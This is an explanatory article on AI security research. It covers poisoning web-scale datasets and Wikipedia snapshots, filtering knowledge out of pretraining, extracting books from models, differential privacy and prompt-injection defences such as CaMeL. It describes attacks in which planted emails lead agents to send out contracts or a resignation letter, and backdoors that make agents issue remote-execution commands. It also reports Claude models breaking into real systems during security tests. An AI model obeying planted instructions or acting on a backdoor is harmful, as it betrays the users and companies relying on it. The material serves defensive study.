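An attacker can cheaply poison a dataset of web images by buying expired domains that its links point to. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports that $60 could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000, because collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year and some domains had expired in the meantime. To find out whether anyone still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it, which then misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time. When they searched two datasets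 for signs of earlier poisoning, they found no malicious case. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

Checking hashes catches this attack. The maintainer records the hash of each picture when adding it to the list, and the downloader discards any picture that no longer matches. Six of the datasets adopted this defence after Carlini and colleagues told their maintainers about the problem. But the check can also discard harmless images. When the team checked one dataset from 2018 five years later, 2.9 million of its 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million had the original hash. The check would have discarded 62% of the surviving images, most of which had presumably only changed size or format. A "perceptual" hash, which ignores small changes, would keep them, but an attacker can alter a malicious picture so that it passes.

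People also have to check the hashes. Two older face datasets included them, but most of the popular download scripts never checked them. Three large datasets published after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

The team's other attack, frontrunning, exploits the way Wikipedia publishes its text. Developers don't usually crawl the live site. They download a snapshot, which Wikipedia makes twice a month by copying articles in a fixed order. An attacker can estimate when the copying program will reach a given article:

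predicted time = start of this snapshot + (time of the article's last copy − start of the last snapshot)

If the program copied an article five hours into the last snapshot, it will probably copy it about five hours into the next. Most of these predictions were accurate to within half an hour. An attacker can therefore make a false edit shortly before the copy. Volunteers may soon remove the edit from the live page, but it stays in the snapshot permanently. Since about a third of reversions take more than an hour, Carlini and colleagues estimated from past records, without editing anything, that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of the English articles. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%. They expect limits on rapid editing and bans on suspicious users to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

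A hash does not protect against frontrunning, because the false text is already in the snapshot when Wikipedia first publishes it, and every later copy matches that original. Wikipedia could reduce the risk by changing when it copies and releases articles. If it copied them in random order over 24 hours, and moderators took 2.5 hours on average to notice vandalism, about 90% of articles would escape a randomly timed edit. It could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before release. Neither measure would stop an edit that looks right to a human reader and affects only a model.

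Common Crawl, the archive that OpenAI and Anthropic both use, is harder to protect than LAION or Wikipedia because it has no trusted original to hash and no moderators. NSA suggests relying on agreement between websites, for instance by accepting a caption for a picture only if the pair appears on many of them. The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it until some infrastructure for trust exists. They also describe filtering malicious material at this scale as "a best-effort endeavor". Both the agencies and Khlaaf and colleagues accept that nobody can fully vouch for pretraining data. The agencies would let a customer rely on a supplier's best effort, whereas Khlaaf and colleagues would not, at least in military systems.

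### Removing knowledge by removing text

The best evidence that controlling data controls behaviour comes from experiments in which developers leave a subject out of pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with knowledge related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed some of these documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

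The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter, and gave them a public multiple-choice test on the subject. The test was flawed, because always picking the longest answer scored 46%. The team removed questions that models could guess from the options alone, and made another version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. Their other abilities did not measurably decline.

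The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on the missing subject for more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training defences. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on about 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 steps. One of the post-training defences, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid this defence, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

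A filter can also work within documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They hid only the medical tokens, so one medical paragraph did not mean discarding a whole article. The largest model then predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the factor was only about 30. The effect of filtering grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models, though the trend may not continue indefinitely.

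Rathi and Radford found that filtering medical content out of a model's training data can make the model easier to train to refuse medical questions, though one might expect it to be worse at recognising them. The model trained with medical tokens replaced by a blank marker learned to refuse medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary requests. The model trained with whole documents removed did worse, and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

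### How long the ignorance lasts

Three hundred million tokens isn't much for an attacker who has the model's parameters. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would take less than $100 of computing. They ran their own experiments on models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters that learn from protein sequences instead of words, and filtered viral proteins out of the training data. Larger unfiltered models were much better than smaller ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Filtered models improved only about a third as much with size, but matched the unfiltered ones on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for about $80 or less, even in the largest model.

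O'Brien and colleagues anticipated this objection. They expect data, rather than computing, to be the attacker's main difficulty, since the relatively harmless dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. This is a reasonable defence for secret or specialised knowledge, but it doesn't apply to knowledge that anyone can download.

Developers may be able to make filtered knowledge harder to restore. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical documents from pretraining, then used some of them to make the model worse at predicting medical text, taking one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. With about a billion parameters, the model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers (roughly 1.6 million words) to match an unfiltered model at predicting such papers. A model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens (about 75,000 words). These figures are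 far below those in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because *DETER* tested how well the model predicted the text of medical papers, not how well it answered questions about them. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes another method, which steers unwanted knowledge into a chosen set of parameters during training so that the developer can then remove them. When some of the data was mislabelled, this method removed the knowledge more thoroughly than filtering did.

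These attacks require access to the parameters, so they mainly concern models that anyone can download. A hospital that rents a model from its developer has less reason to worry about them than about what the model reads in use. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to a question, the models used it well. This could be an advantage for a closed model, because the provider could keep sensitive knowledge in a database that only trusted users' requests can reach. But it also means filtering can't stop a model from acting on a malicious document that it retrieves.

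Filtering has worked less well on toxic language and on willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can pick up such tendencies from almost any text, whereas precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents. If they are right, a backdoor should resemble knowledge in this respect, because a model is unlikely to learn an arbitrary trigger without training on documents that contain it. Removing all those documents should prevent the backdoor.

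Poisoned documents are harder to filter out than documents on a known topic such as medicine. Medical articles are easy to recognise, and a filter that misses a few will still leave a model ignorant of most medicine. A poisoned document may look like anything, its author may have tested it against common filters, and a few hundred that get through may be enough for the attack to work. The filtering experiments therefore show that developers can prevent behaviour whose source they can recognise, but they are much weaker evidence that developers can keep out documents planted by an adversary.

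### What a model reveals about its training data

Training data extraction is possible because a model memorises some of its training text, meaning that its parameters make that text a very likely output. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), researchers commonly test for this by giving the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and checking whether it produces the other 50.

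In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. All four models have since had successors. Starting from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they recovered 95.8% of the book almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass safeguards in the Claude and GPT models, but not in the other two. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies. The experiments covered eleven books still in copyright, and most recovered 10% or less of the book.

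A model can reproduce text verbatim without having memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) reports a case in which capable models reproduced text they had never trained on as often as training text, because they were copying it from the prompt. Researchers therefore need to compare the two rates before they claim extraction. Copying is unlikely to explain the reproduction of the novel, since the prompt supplied only its opening. But a famous novel is an extreme case, with many copies and quotations online. A hospital can't use these results to estimate how likely it is that someone could extract one patient's letter from a model that was trained on it once.

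### Differential privacy and its price

Differential privacy can put a limit on that likelihood. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one record is missing from D′. A training method is differentially private if, for any set S of possible trained models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

Epsilon (ε) measures how much difference one record can make, and smaller values mean more privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for failure. If both are close to zero, an attacker who studies the trained model learns almost nothing about whether the record was in the training data.

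Google used this method for all of pretraining when it built VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, report an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. With ε at 2, the factor e^ε is about 7.4, so an attacker who thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain passage was in the training data could become at most about 88% sure after examining the model.

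The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, or about 770 words. It weakens quickly when the same information appears in several sequences, because the factors multiply. For three sequences, the factor is about 400. For seven, the most times the team might have sampled one document, it exceeds a million. The same arithmetic applies to poisoning, so differential privacy limits what one planted sequence can do to a model but guarantees practically nothing against someone who plants hundreds.

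To achieve the guarantee, the developer changes the averaging step in training. The program first shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, so that no sequence has too much influence. It then adds random noise to the average to hide whatever influence remains. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that nobody can hide every contributor and still get the average exactly right. The unavoidable error grows with the number of parameters and the strictness of the guarantee, and shrinks as contributors are added.

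VaultGemma's training added noise for each of the model's billion parameters, and the total length of that noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters, here about 32,000. Under the published settings, each update averaged about 518,000 sequences, which reduced the noise to about 4% of the maximum gradient length. If each update had averaged only 1,000 sequences with the same noise setting, the noise would have been about 19 times that maximum. Model size therefore matters here, although it didn't in the poisoning theorem once the error was measured relative to the contributions. A developer can compensate with huge amounts of data and computing, but a hospital with a few thousand records doesn't have enough data to do so.

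The protection worked in practice. The team prompted VaultGemma with the beginnings of about a million training passages and detected no memorisation, whereas all the earlier and later Gemma models they tested, which were trained without differential privacy, showed some. But VaultGemma correctly answered 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for the Gemma 3 model with the same number of parameters. On an easy science test, the scores were 52% and 71%. Some of this gap probably comes from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 recipe. Sinha and colleagues compare its usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

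Models trained with differential privacy also produce more false statements. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles that were too recent for its pretraining, then had it write articles on the same topics. For topics in AI, 37.7% of its statements were correct without differential privacy, 33.8% with an ε of 16, and 31.6% with an ε of 8. The difference between no privacy and an ε of 16 was not statistically significant for these topics, though it was for science topics. The model scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so at the strictest setting it had apparently learned nothing useful from the articles. The private models tended to replace rare facts with false ones rather than leave them out.

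That is a serious drawback in medicine, where a rare fact about one patient may be the one that matters. A hospital can avoid much of the problem by keeping patients' records out of training and retrieving them when a doctor asks. Ordinary access controls can then protect the records. But the model will be reading documents that somebody may have tampered with.

### What customers inherit from a developer

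Few organisations could do all this work themselves, but they may not need to. Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2021 that products can inherit a foundation model's protections as well as its flaws. A developer who secured one model would therefore secure thousands of applications, and could afford to spend far more on the task than any single customer. How well this works varies from one security control to another.

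| Control | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Hash published with a dataset | Changes after the maintainer recorded the hash | Data that was bad from the start |
| Digital signature | Changes by anyone without the signer's key | A dishonest or deceived signer |
| Provenance record | Hidden changes, and long searches for the source of known poison | Hostile material from a correctly recorded source |
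| Random or delayed snapshots | Edits timed to beat the moderators | Subtle edits that moderators accept |
| Agreement among websites | Poison on a few sites | An attacker with many sites |
| Access limits and encryption | Theft and tampering in storage or transit | Hostile public sources, and extraction from the trained model |
| Filtering by subject | Knowledge found only in recognisable documents | Disguised documents, retrieved text and later fine-tuning |
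| Differential privacy | Memorisation of a single record | Information repeated in many records, and more factual errors |
| Monitoring for drift | Gradual loss of accuracy, and crude attacks | A backdoor before anyone uses its trigger |

Filtering supports the argument best, because the models in *Deep Ignorance* still lacked the filtered knowledge after harmless fine-tuning of the kind that customers do. Differential privacy supports it less, because Google's guarantee for VaultGemma covers only Google's pretraining data. A hospital that fine-tuned the model on its own letters would need a separate guarantee for them. A developer's care over pretraining also cannot protect the documents that a customer's system retrieves.

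Customers also need a way to know what the developer did. NSA advises them to ask for formal certification that the training data contained no *known* compromised material, but a developer could honestly certify this after barely checking the data. The agencies go further and suggest that developers disclose how they filter data and provide test results showing that the filtering works. For example, a developer could plant harmless test documents in its own data and report how many the filter caught, although a real attacker's documents might be better disguised.

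## The case for limiting what an unsecured model can do

A customer who can't find out how carefully a developer filtered the training data can still decide what the model can access. Some security engineers think this decision matters more than the training data. They assume an attacker will sometimes manipulate the model, and they design the rest of the system so that a manipulated model can do little harm. Prompt injection worries them most, because the attacker only has to send an email or publish a web page that the model will read.

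### Why prompt injection has no simple fix

Web developers have dealt with a similar problem for nearly 30 years. Many websites keep their records in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. If a site pastes a visitor's words straight into a command, the visitor can type text that the database runs as part of the command. Developers call this SQL injection and prevent it with parameterised queries. The developer writes the command with a gap in it, and the site sends the visitor's text separately to fill the gap, so the database treats whatever the visitor types as data.

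David C warns developers not to expect the same fix to work for prompt injection, because instructions and data reach a language model as one sequence of tokens. He accepts that developers can make attacks harder by marking outside text as data or training the model to prioritize the developers' instructions. He is more wary of filters that block known phrases, because attackers can keep rewording their instructions.

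David C prefers to think of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. Engineers can usually repair such a program, but he argues that nobody can fully repair a model. Designers should therefore plan for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. He also recommends a rule that two software developers worked out in an online discussion: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, a model reading a stranger's email should not be able to open company files that the stranger may not open.

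OpenAI also expects the flaw to persist, describing prompt injection in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company trained a model to attack the agent in its Atlas browser, then trained the agent to resist the attacks that worked. In one such attack, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email led the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which defenders can make rarer and harder to carry out but can't eliminate. The Decoder, in *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, objects that people can learn to spot scams, whereas only the developer can fix an agent.

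Training lowers the success rate of a single attack, but an attacker who can try many times may still be likely to succeed. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced. Attacks on the model as a coding agent succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would have succeeded about 99% of the time. The lower figure suggests that the model consistently resisted some attacks.

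### An assistant that reads email and sends files

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. An email in her inbox contains the meeting notes, with the document's name and Bob's address. An attacker has added a sentence to the notes instructing the assistant to send the company's contracts to an outside address.

With no limits, the assistant can read everything Ana can read and send anything to anyone. It opens the notes, and if the model follows the planted sentence, the assistant sends the contracts outside the company. Ana may not notice, because Bob can still get his document.

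Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system gets only the access it needs. The operator could let the assistant open only one folder of documents meant for sharing and email only people inside the company, which would put the contracts out of reach. But *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that a manipulated assistant could still email a colleague and ask them to approve something risky or ignore a security alert. The email limit would also stop the assistant from writing to Bob if he works for another company. Least privilege suits narrower jobs better. If Ana only wants summaries of her inbox, the operator can remove the sending tool, and the planted sentence could then only distort a summary.

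The assistant could instead show Ana the recipient and the file, and wait for her approval. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this a small burden at a desktop computer but a much larger one by voice. Ana would probably notice a strange address, though perhaps not one that differs from Bob's by a single letter. She could also miss information that an attack had hidden in the message as non-printing characters. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, warns that users who face constant requests may get tired and start approving everything. He gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged.

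A more thorough approach is to keep the email away from the part of the system that decides what to do. Before the assistant opens any email, the model writes a plan: find the notes, extract the document's name, extract Bob's address, fetch the document, send it. Ordinary software then carries out only these steps. The planted sentence can't add a step, because the plan was complete before the assistant read the email. But it can still change what goes into the steps. If it supplied the name of a contract and the attacker's address, the assistant would follow the plan and send the contract to the attacker.

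In 2023, Willison, who had named prompt injection the year before, proposed a stricter separation that uses two models. A privileged model takes Ana's request and plans the work, but never sees an email. The emails go to a quarantined model that has no tools. When the quarantined model finds Bob's address, ordinary software stores it under a label such as "$address", and the privileged model uses the label without seeing the address itself. The planted sentence therefore never reaches the model that has the tools, although the quarantined model can still return the wrong address.

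### Google DeepMind's CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) adds a way to catch the wrong address. The privileged model turns Ana's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tags every value with its source and who may read it. Each value inherits the tags of whatever it came from, so an address taken from an email is as untrusted as the email. Before using a tool, the interpreter checks the tags against rules that people wrote in advance.

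In Ana's case, one rule might allow the assistant to send a file only to someone who already has permission to read it. If the quarantined model returns the attacker's address, the interpreter blocks the message or asks Ana, because the attacker has no permission to read the contract. The wording of the planted sentence doesn't matter, since the interpreter checks only the tags. If Bob's address is on a trusted list, the assistant can send him his document without asking Ana, so she has fewer requests to approve and may read them more carefully.

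Somebody has to write these rules and keep them up to date, which the CaMeL paper lists as a limitation. Willison admits that he struggles to think through such policies, even after two decades of work on application security.

The design also depends on a planner that wasn't compromised in training. According to Narisetty and colleagues, research of this kind usually assumes that the attacker controls some of the text an agent reads but not the model's parameters. A planner with a backdoor could write a harmful program without any injected instructions. The interpreter would still check each step, so the planner could only do damage that the rules allowed. CaMeL therefore reduces the need to trust the training data but doesn't remove it.

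Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an assistant at work. It has 97 tasks: 16 in banking, 21 in the messaging service Slack, 20 in travel and 40 in office software, according to *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026). The benchmark combines these tasks with planted instructions to make 629 attack cases. It measures how many tasks the assistant completes and how often it does what the attacker wanted. Narisetty and colleagues report that, with OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an assistant without defences. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens. None of the attacks it is meant to stop succeeded.

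Those kinds leave out some dangers. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two side channels, which let an attacker learn a secret from the program's behaviour without receiving the secret. For example, an attacker might make the program stop with an error only if a certain fact is true, and then watch whether it stops.

### Tasks that CaMeL can no longer do

CaMeL's planner has to write the whole program before the system reads the email, so it struggles when the email determines what to do next. "Read Bob's message and do what he asks" is a reasonable request from Ana, but no planner can list the steps without reading the message. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an assistant to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 tasks that all require such changes, covering shopping, software projects and daily life. Each task also includes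 a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first.

The table gives their results for OpenAI's GPT-4o with several defences.

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53% | 38% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as data | 55% | 28% |
| PIGuard | Uses a classifier to detect planted instructions | 10% | 2% |
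| Progent | Checks each tool call against rules that change during the task | 7% | 2% |
| DRIFT | Plans first, but can approve changes to the plan | 30% | 1% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the program first and tracks the data | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Its perfect security score here is not evidence of safety, because an assistant that gets nothing done gives an attack little chance to work. The test may also have disadvantaged designs that rely on approval, since Li and colleagues instructed the agents to finish without asking the user to confirm anything. But the result shows that CaMeL's good score on AgentDojo depends heavily on tasks that an assistant can plan in advance. DRIFT was the best compromise among the designs that restrict what an agent may do, but it still reduced GPT-4o's ability to complete tasks by almost half.

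A planner can recover some of this ability by preparing for many possibilities. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that look at a computer screen and click on things. The planner never sees the screen, so it writes a program with a branch for each situation that might arise, such as a cookie notice covering the page. These programs contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 in CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo. The protected system was tested on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had managed without protection. It completed 57% of them in at least one of five attempts, and 28% when given only one attempt per task.

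An attacker could no longer add actions to the program, but could still influence which branch it took, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's website. CaMeL's rules about data are hard to apply here because "click at this point on the screen" lacks the clear meaning of an action like "send this file to this person". The team tried two substitutes, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and having a second model confirm each click, and found attacks that got past both.

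### Attackers who know the defence

Most published results on defences come from testing them against attacks that already existed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against adaptive attackers, who know how a defence works and keep changing the attack until it succeeds. The attacks came from automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 people. Some of the defences protect against prompt injection, and others against users who try to get harmful answers out of a model.

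The original papers for most of the twelve defenses reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the adaptive attacks beat most of the defenses more than 90% of the time. Standard AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Spotlighting as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive ones more than 95%. PIGuard did better than most, with adaptive attacks succeeding 71% of the time. On a selected set of cases, automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors together succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, so these rates don't predict how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

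All twelve defences work by changing the model's instructions or training, or by trying to detect malicious text. None resembles CaMeL, which five of the study's researchers had also worked on. The study therefore strongly supports the assumption that an attacker can manipulate the model, but it didn't test whether limits outside the model would hold.

In *AgentDyn*, Li and colleagues thought the most practical defence was Meta SecAlign, a version of the Llama model with extra training to ignore planted instructions. It completed 53% of their tasks under attack, and 9% of the attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues had already beaten the same defence 96% of the time on AgentDojo. The difference probably comes from the attacks, since Li and colleagues used one standard template and acknowledge that their attacks are relatively weak. Meta SecAlign may suit a shopping assistant that nobody has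 much reason to attack, but it would be a poor choice for a system that holds state secrets.

Researchers have only begun to test limits outside the model in the same way. Narisetty and colleagues, of the security firm LaunchSafe, attacked Progent, which checks every tool call with ordinary software but lets a language model write and update the rules. In their tests with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. Their own attack, which tried to persuade the rule-writing model to allow the malicious action, succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But Progent also cut the share of tasks completed under standard attacks from 45% to 27%.

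This is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers suspect that their disguise made the planted instruction too mild to influence the agent. In the office tasks, which made up a third of the test, the small model ignored every attack even without a defence. They also didn't try an attack that uses only permitted tools, which might be the best way to get around Progent. LaunchSafe has an interest in the outcome because it builds products on this type of defence, although the team is frank about these weaknesses.

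A larger test in October 2026 was less favourable. *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark for planted instructions, adapted CaMeL and Progent for agents that work through a command shell, which runs typed commands. It tested five models, with 200 combinations of attack and task for each defence. In nine of the ten comparisons, it found no distinguishable difference between the attacks' success rates with and without the defence. Progent also reduced the agents' usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models where this was measured.

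The result applies only to these adaptations, and the original CaMeL might have done better. But the result fits the experience with screen-clicking agents. A rule about a tool that only sends email can be precise, whereas a single shell command can do almost anything, so a rule that permits useful commands may permit harmful ones too. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that uses a language model to invent new attacks on each defence, similarly notes that limits on actions require a clear specification of what the agent is supposed to do, even though nobody has to recognise an attack.

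### Checking the output

A designer can also let an untrusted model do the work, then check the result before anyone relies on it. The simplest check restricts the form of the answer. Suppose Ana wants to forward this month's invoices to the accounts department. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest giving each file to a separate model that may answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file can still be forwarded by mistake, but it can't pass on instructions or affect the other files.

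Software can also check a plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a model checker to CaMeL, which is a program that examines every route through a simplified version of another program. One plan in the paper reads messages from a chat channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and sends him a message. This plan would break a rule against messaging untrusted recipients, because the address comes from text that anyone in the channel could have written. The checker would reject the plan before any tool ran and report the route that broke the rule, so that the planner could try again.

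The checker can also enforce rules about a whole plan, which CaMeL's step-by-step checks can't easily do. For example, a company might require that its assistant never finish while a security incident is open. The simplified version treats a loop as if it could run any number of times, so the checker may reject some safe plans, which is a reasonable tradeoff where a harmful action would be hard to undo.

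Mathematical proof is the strictest check. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs in the code. Such proofs used to take experts years. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

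A formal proof is a series of small steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A proof checker tests every step and accepts the proof only if the steps lead to the stated conclusion, regardless of who wrote it. If a poisoned model claimed that an unsafe program was safe, a correct checker would reject any proof it offered, because a false claim has no valid proof. Nobody would need to know what the model had learned from its training data. For the kinds of work that can be checked this way, this is the best answer so far to the worry that the data is untraceable.

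A proof guarantees only the property stated in its specification. If a specification says only that a sorting program must return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, since an empty list is never out of order. The specification should also have required the program to return the same items it received. One of Anthropic's proofs shows that certain single-threaded test programs, built from a library for RISC-V chips, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The programs could still give wrong answers, or crash on a longer input. If the model also writes the specification, a mistake or deliberate tampering could make it too weak to be useful, so someone who understands what the software is for has to read the specification.

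### Advice and misplaced trust

Much of what people want from a foundation model has no such specification. Nobody can write a formula for a good summary of a patient's record. Limits on tools don't help much either, because the model outputs text and the reader acts on it. If planted text leads a model to leave a drug allergy out of a summary, the interpreter has no suspicious tool call to block, and the doctor prescribes the drug herself. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers explicitly excluded this kind of harm from their aims. The hospital could use ordinary software to show the doctor the original allergy list beside the summary, but that protects only the facts that someone thought to display.

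These designs also depend on correct labels and settings. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so if Ana copies text from a malicious web page into her request, the planner will treat the attacker's words as hers. FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft, treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. Mistakes in settings can also remove a boundary. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests because a misconfiguration had connected a supposed simulation to the internet.

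## How little tampered data is enough to change a model

CaMeL and similar designs assume that nobody has tampered with the model that plans the work. The safety of that assumption depends partly on how much training data an attacker must control to change the model. Researchers used to express this as a percentage, and Souly and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that gave the attacker 0.1% of the pretraining data. Developers train larger models on more text. A common rule of thumb calls for about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. An attacker who had to supply 0.1% of those tokens would need about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. For a collection of 10 trillion tokens, the attacker would need about 6 million such documents. If attackers must control a fixed percentage of the data, larger models are safer, because few attackers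 could plant that much text.

### Why 250 documents were enough

Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on the amount of text that the rule of thumb recommends, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. For each of the eight combinations of size and text amount, they mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and ran each training three times. The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

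The team measured success by perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 or 500 documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter models, but 250 documents worked about equally well on both.

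The poisoned share of the largest model's training data was tiny:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

That is about one token in 620,000. For the smallest model, the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the recommended amount of text.

Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text they train on. This can't be the whole explanation, because the attack also worked about equally well when models of the same size trained on different amounts of clean text. No settled theory explains why the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) derives, for a simplified model, how the damage should grow with the amount of poisoned data, but leaves open whether this holds for real language models.

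The team also tried a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. To save computing, they continued training an existing model, Pythia, with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. One of the backdoored models scored within a percentage point of the original on all eight standard tests they ran, so a customer would not have suspected a problem from its scores.

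These experiments leave many questions unanswered. Producing gibberish is probably among the easiest behaviours to teach a model, and an attacker could do little with it except make a service useless. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and a short course of simulated safety training, in which the model learned to answer German questions in English, removed it almost completely. However, that training directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a real developer may not know which behaviour to train against. The largest model tested was also far smaller than today's leading models, which train on at least 40 times as much text. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic post-training.

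### Backdoors that survive post-training

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did demonstrate one in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent issue a command that would let an attacker run programs on the user's machine.

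The team tested two kinds of trigger. One was an ordinary string of characters that could already be in the user's request. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. Because a real agent would encounter the trigger many times, the team counted an attack as successful if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size (parameters) | Success with the ordinary trigger | Success with the rare trigger |
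|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without a trigger, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. The poisoned and clean 4-billion-parameter models scored about the same on general tests, averaging 58.5% and 58.3%.

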